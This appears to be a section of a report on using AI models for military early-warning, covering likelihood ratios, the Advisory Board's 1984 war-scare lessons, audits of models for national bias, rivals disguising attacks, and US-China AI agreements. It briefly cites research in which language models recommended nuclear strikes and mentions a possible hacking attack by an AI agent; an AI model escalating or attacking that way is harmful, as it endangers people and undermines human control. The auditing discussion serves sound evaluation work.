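The files could preserve old errors. In August 1984 American analysts explained some new Warsaw Pact command posts as part of a one-time exercise, but the posts kept operating long after the exercise ended. The file should keep the analysts' explanation, with its date, and put the later discovery beside it. The Board thought somebody should review the ordinary explanations in that estimate, and expected some to prove wrong.

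### What the software should report

A warning model could report only the likelihood ratio, as voice-recognition software does, and leave the starting estimate of the chance of attack to a named official. Anyone who disagreed with that estimate could then substitute their own and see how much the answer changed.

A reported ratio can still be wrong or misread. For field hospitals, a developer who used quiet days as the harmless cases would report 60 instead of 6. Officials may also take a ratio of 6 to mean that an attack is six times as likely as not, which would be true only if the odds were even before they considered the hospitals.

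Multiplying the ratios for separate signs can overstate the chance of attack. Suppose fuel convoys also have a ratio of 6, but only because they accompany every field hospital. Someone who multiplies the two ratios will get 36 and put the chance of attack at 42 per cent, when it is still 11 per cent because the convoys add no new evidence. The software therefore has to report one ratio for the signs taken together.

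Officials also need to know what else could explain the evidence. Of the 980 invented build-ups that ended without an attack, suppose 50 were the work of frightened states:

| Why the state built up its forces | Build-ups | With field hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| To attack | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Because it feared an attack | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| For a routine exercise | 930 | 78 (8%) |

The presence of field hospitals is a good way to tell preparation for an attack from an exercise, but a poor way to tell it from a build-up driven by fear. Of the 110 build-ups with field hospitals, 11 per cent led to an attack and 18 per cent came from fear, so a rival that sets them up is more likely to be frightened than aggressive. An official who saw only the attack figure wouldn't know that.

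An official can also use the table to set the threshold. Frightened states account for 20 of the 98 false alarms. If mobilisation could provoke only these states into war, about three in four of them would have to start one to produce the 15 per cent risk that raised the threshold to 17 per cent. An official who thinks that implausible should use a lower threshold.

Requiring the software to list several explanations won't help if only one of them affects the model's conclusion or the reader's. American analysts included alternative scenarios in both of their 1984 estimates, but the Board found that they had defended a strongly worded interpretation by explaining away the facts that didn't fit. A language model can write a paragraph about the rival's fears and then reach a conclusion that doesn't reflect it. A reviewer could check for this by adding evidence of fear to the file, such as an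 intercepted order to prepare shelters, and seeing whether the probabilities change.

### The Advisory Board's two weights

The Board wanted analysts to give every major explanation two weights, one for how probable it was and one for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. It called this a comparative risk assessment. The probabilities could be as rough as "two to one".

It suggested three explanations for Soviet behaviour in the early 1980s. Soviet leaders might have been using propaganda to slow the American arms build-up. Factions in the Kremlin might have been exaggerating the American threat during a power struggle. Or the leaders might really have believed that the United States was seeking the superiority it would need to strike first.

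The Board argued that if the Americans had wrongly believed the Soviets were afraid, they probably wouldn't have done anything to make war more likely. But if they had wrongly dismissed that fear, they might have held a provocative exercise or moved forces in a way that set off the Soviet warning system.

The Board gave no formula, but the simplest way to combine the weights is to multiply them. Suppose analysts had put propaganda at 60 per cent, a power struggle at 25 and real fear at 15, and thought that wrongly dismissing the fear would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly dismissing either of the others. The scores would be 60, 25 and 300, so fear would be by far the most important explanation to plan for, even though it was the least likely.

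This use of worst-case thinking favours restraint, because the worst case is that the rival is afraid. But the result depends on which explanations analysts include. The Board's three examples didn't include a planned Soviet attack. If analysts had added one with a probability of 2 per cent and 200 times the harm, it would have scored 400 and ranked first. An alarmist could make almost any explanation rank first by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

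Officials still have to decide how to respond to the scores. A high score for fear is a reason to postpone an exercise, and a high score for attack is a reason to raise readiness. When both are high, officials should look for measures that would help in either case, such as protecting aircraft on the ground.

Support for this proposal comes from hindsight about the war scare and from the 1983 panel, which criticised an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting". Nobody ran a trial in which some analysts used the two weights and others didn't. The Board expected the method to work only if policymakers insisted on it, and it warned against bland assessments in which readers couldn't tell what the authors had concluded.

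It also endorsed the panel's advice that every estimate should list future developments that would change its conclusions. This is easy to apply to software. Before a crisis, an agency could write down how far its threat estimate should fall if the rival sent a division home, then check whether the model lowers it that much. A model that had learned to interpret concessions as Dulles did would not lower it enough.

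### Tests for a hostile model

An auditor can describe a build-up, ask the model how likely an attack is, and then ask again with only the country's name changed. An evaluation cited by Jensen and colleagues gives reason to expect different answers. It used United Nations Security Council records and found that language models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

Some countries do attack their neighbours more often, so a model can give different estimates for two countries without being biased. A better test is whether the same sign multiplies the odds of an attack by the same factor for both. If field hospitals raise the model's estimate from 10 to 40 per cent for Russia and from 1 to about 6 per cent for Poland, the odds rise about sixfold in both cases. The model's estimates are higher for Russia, but it gives the evidence equal weight. If the odds rose sixfold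 for Poland and thirtyfold for Russia, the auditor would want a good reason, such as a known difference in how the two armies use field hospitals.

The auditor has to ask each question many times and shuffle the answer options, since models often respond inconsistently. She should also ask in other languages. Research that Jensen and colleagues cite found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

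The answers a model can choose from matter too. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms-control responses proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options omitted. A warning model that must choose between "attack preparation" and "exercise" cannot answer that the rival is frightened or that the evidence is too thin.

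A name swap can fail if other details reveal the country. A file that mentions the Suwałki Gap is about Russia and its neighbours, whatever country names the auditor substitutes. The auditor could also replace the place names, but the model may then treat the case as fiction.

The auditor could also score the model's calibration on crises that its developers kept out of the training data, including many that ended peacefully. She shouldn't use only peaceful ones, because a model that always gave an estimate of zero would get a perfect score. She should also check the alarming cases separately, because a reasonable average can hide large errors in them. The model trained on quiet days would give an average estimate of about 6 per cent over all 980 harmless build-ups, but 55 per cent for those with field hospitals.

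This test can work with few cases. Suppose the auditor finds 20 past build-ups with field hospitals, chosen without regard to how they ended, and 2 of them led to attacks. If the model's 55 per cent were right, the chance of seeing 2 or fewer attacks would be less than one in 20,000. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish an estimate of 11 per cent from one of 5 per cent, but enough to expose the large errors that matter most here. To test a language model, the auditor would need crises that happened after its training ended, because the model might otherwise have learned the outcomes from its training data.

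An agency could also train several versions of its model on different mixtures of cases and run them all on a live crisis. If the estimates ranged from 5 to 55 per cent, officials would learn that the answer depended mainly on the choice of training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly recommend training a set of models on different kinds of data, with analysts comparing the outputs and treating them as data points rather than finished intelligence. They propose this mainly to avoid the cost and security problems of putting everything into one system, but it would also help to reveal bias.

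If the agency used models from different companies, they would probably disagree on some assessments. In the escalation scenarios that Jensen and colleagues wrote, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their choices. The agency couldn't tell from a disagreement which model was right, and the models might agree only because they had all learned from the same newspapers. Jensen and colleagues also advise testing the finished system, because a model may behave differently once an agency adds its own instructions, documents and tools.

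### When the rival disguises an attack

Any remedy that lowers a model's threat ratings for military exercises gives an aggressor a reason to disguise its attack as an exercise. Russia used Zapad-2021 this way, and in 1973 Israeli analysts mistook Egypt's build-up for an annual exercise.

A rival that learns which signs a model uses could hide them until the last moment. In the invented example, a build-up without field hospitals has a 0.9 per cent chance of ending in an attack. If attackers hide their hospitals so well that the sign becomes no more common before attacks than before exercises, the chance returns to the original 2 per cent, so the model's error is small. But if they hide five independent signs of the same strength equally well, a model that relies on those signs and sees none of them will put the chance at about 1 in 2,800, when it is still 1 in 50.

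Worst-case data would have helped here. A model trained on equal numbers of attacks and exercises would have estimated the chance of this disguised attack at 1.7 per cent, which is nearly right, but only because two errors happen to cancel out.

A more dependable fix is to limit how much missing signs can lower the threat estimate, and to give more weight to preparations an attack requires, such as stockpiling enough ammunition for weeks of fighting. A rival could still hide these, but doing so would weaken the attack somewhat. Balakrishnan and colleagues call detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical technical challenge, and note that people with deceptive intentions are hard to capture in training data.

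An agency could ask its own officers to write scenarios in which an attack looks like an exercise. Training on invented attacks can make a model too suspicious, so it is safest to use these scenarios only for testing. If the developers also train on them, they have to correct for how many they added.

### Measures between states

Governments can also reduce misreadings by telling each other more. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes confidence-building measures as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust or preventing escalation. Past examples include exchanging information, verifying the other side's actions and accepting limits on military activity. Puscas lists AI forecasting tools and the use of language models for intelligence among the possible causes of miscalculation, but leaves the choice of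 measures to later discussions.

The United States and China agreed in 2014 to notify each other of major military activities. In May 2024 their officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments talked about AI again in September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and names mistrust as one obstacle.

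After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House didn't define an incident. A hacking attack by an AI agent would presumably count. A false alarm from warning software might not, because the government that received it may not know it was false, or may not want to admit it nearly acted on it.

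Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum may matter more for warning than the AI channel, since it could cover troop movements whether or not software was involved. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details.

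In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both sides keep the promise, it won't remove a biased estimate, and the official who mobilises because her screen shows 55 per cent would still be complying with the agreement.

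The best argument for a communication channel is theoretical. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, two peaceful states always recover from a misreading if each can see that the other has made one. A government could use a channel to tell its rival, "Our patrols are responding to an alarm that we are still checking." But the rival would have to believe it, and an aggressor could send the same message to buy time. Advance notice of exercises has a similar weakness, because an announced exercise is good cover for an attack. Notice is more useful if foreign inspectors can come and count the ammunition.

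A state can do some of this without an agreement. The Board suggested that the United States review how it managed its own military exercises and intelligence collection. American commanders had wide freedom in how they exercised their forces, and some used it more aggressively than others.

American agencies had also supplied some of the evidence for Soviet fears. The FBI told the Board that some double agents, who pretended to spy for the Soviets while working for the Americans, handed over material that could suggest the United States was able and willing to strike first. An official could have checked how each document would look in Moscow and removed the most alarming material, but the Soviets might soon have stopped trusting a double agent who delivered only reassuring secrets.
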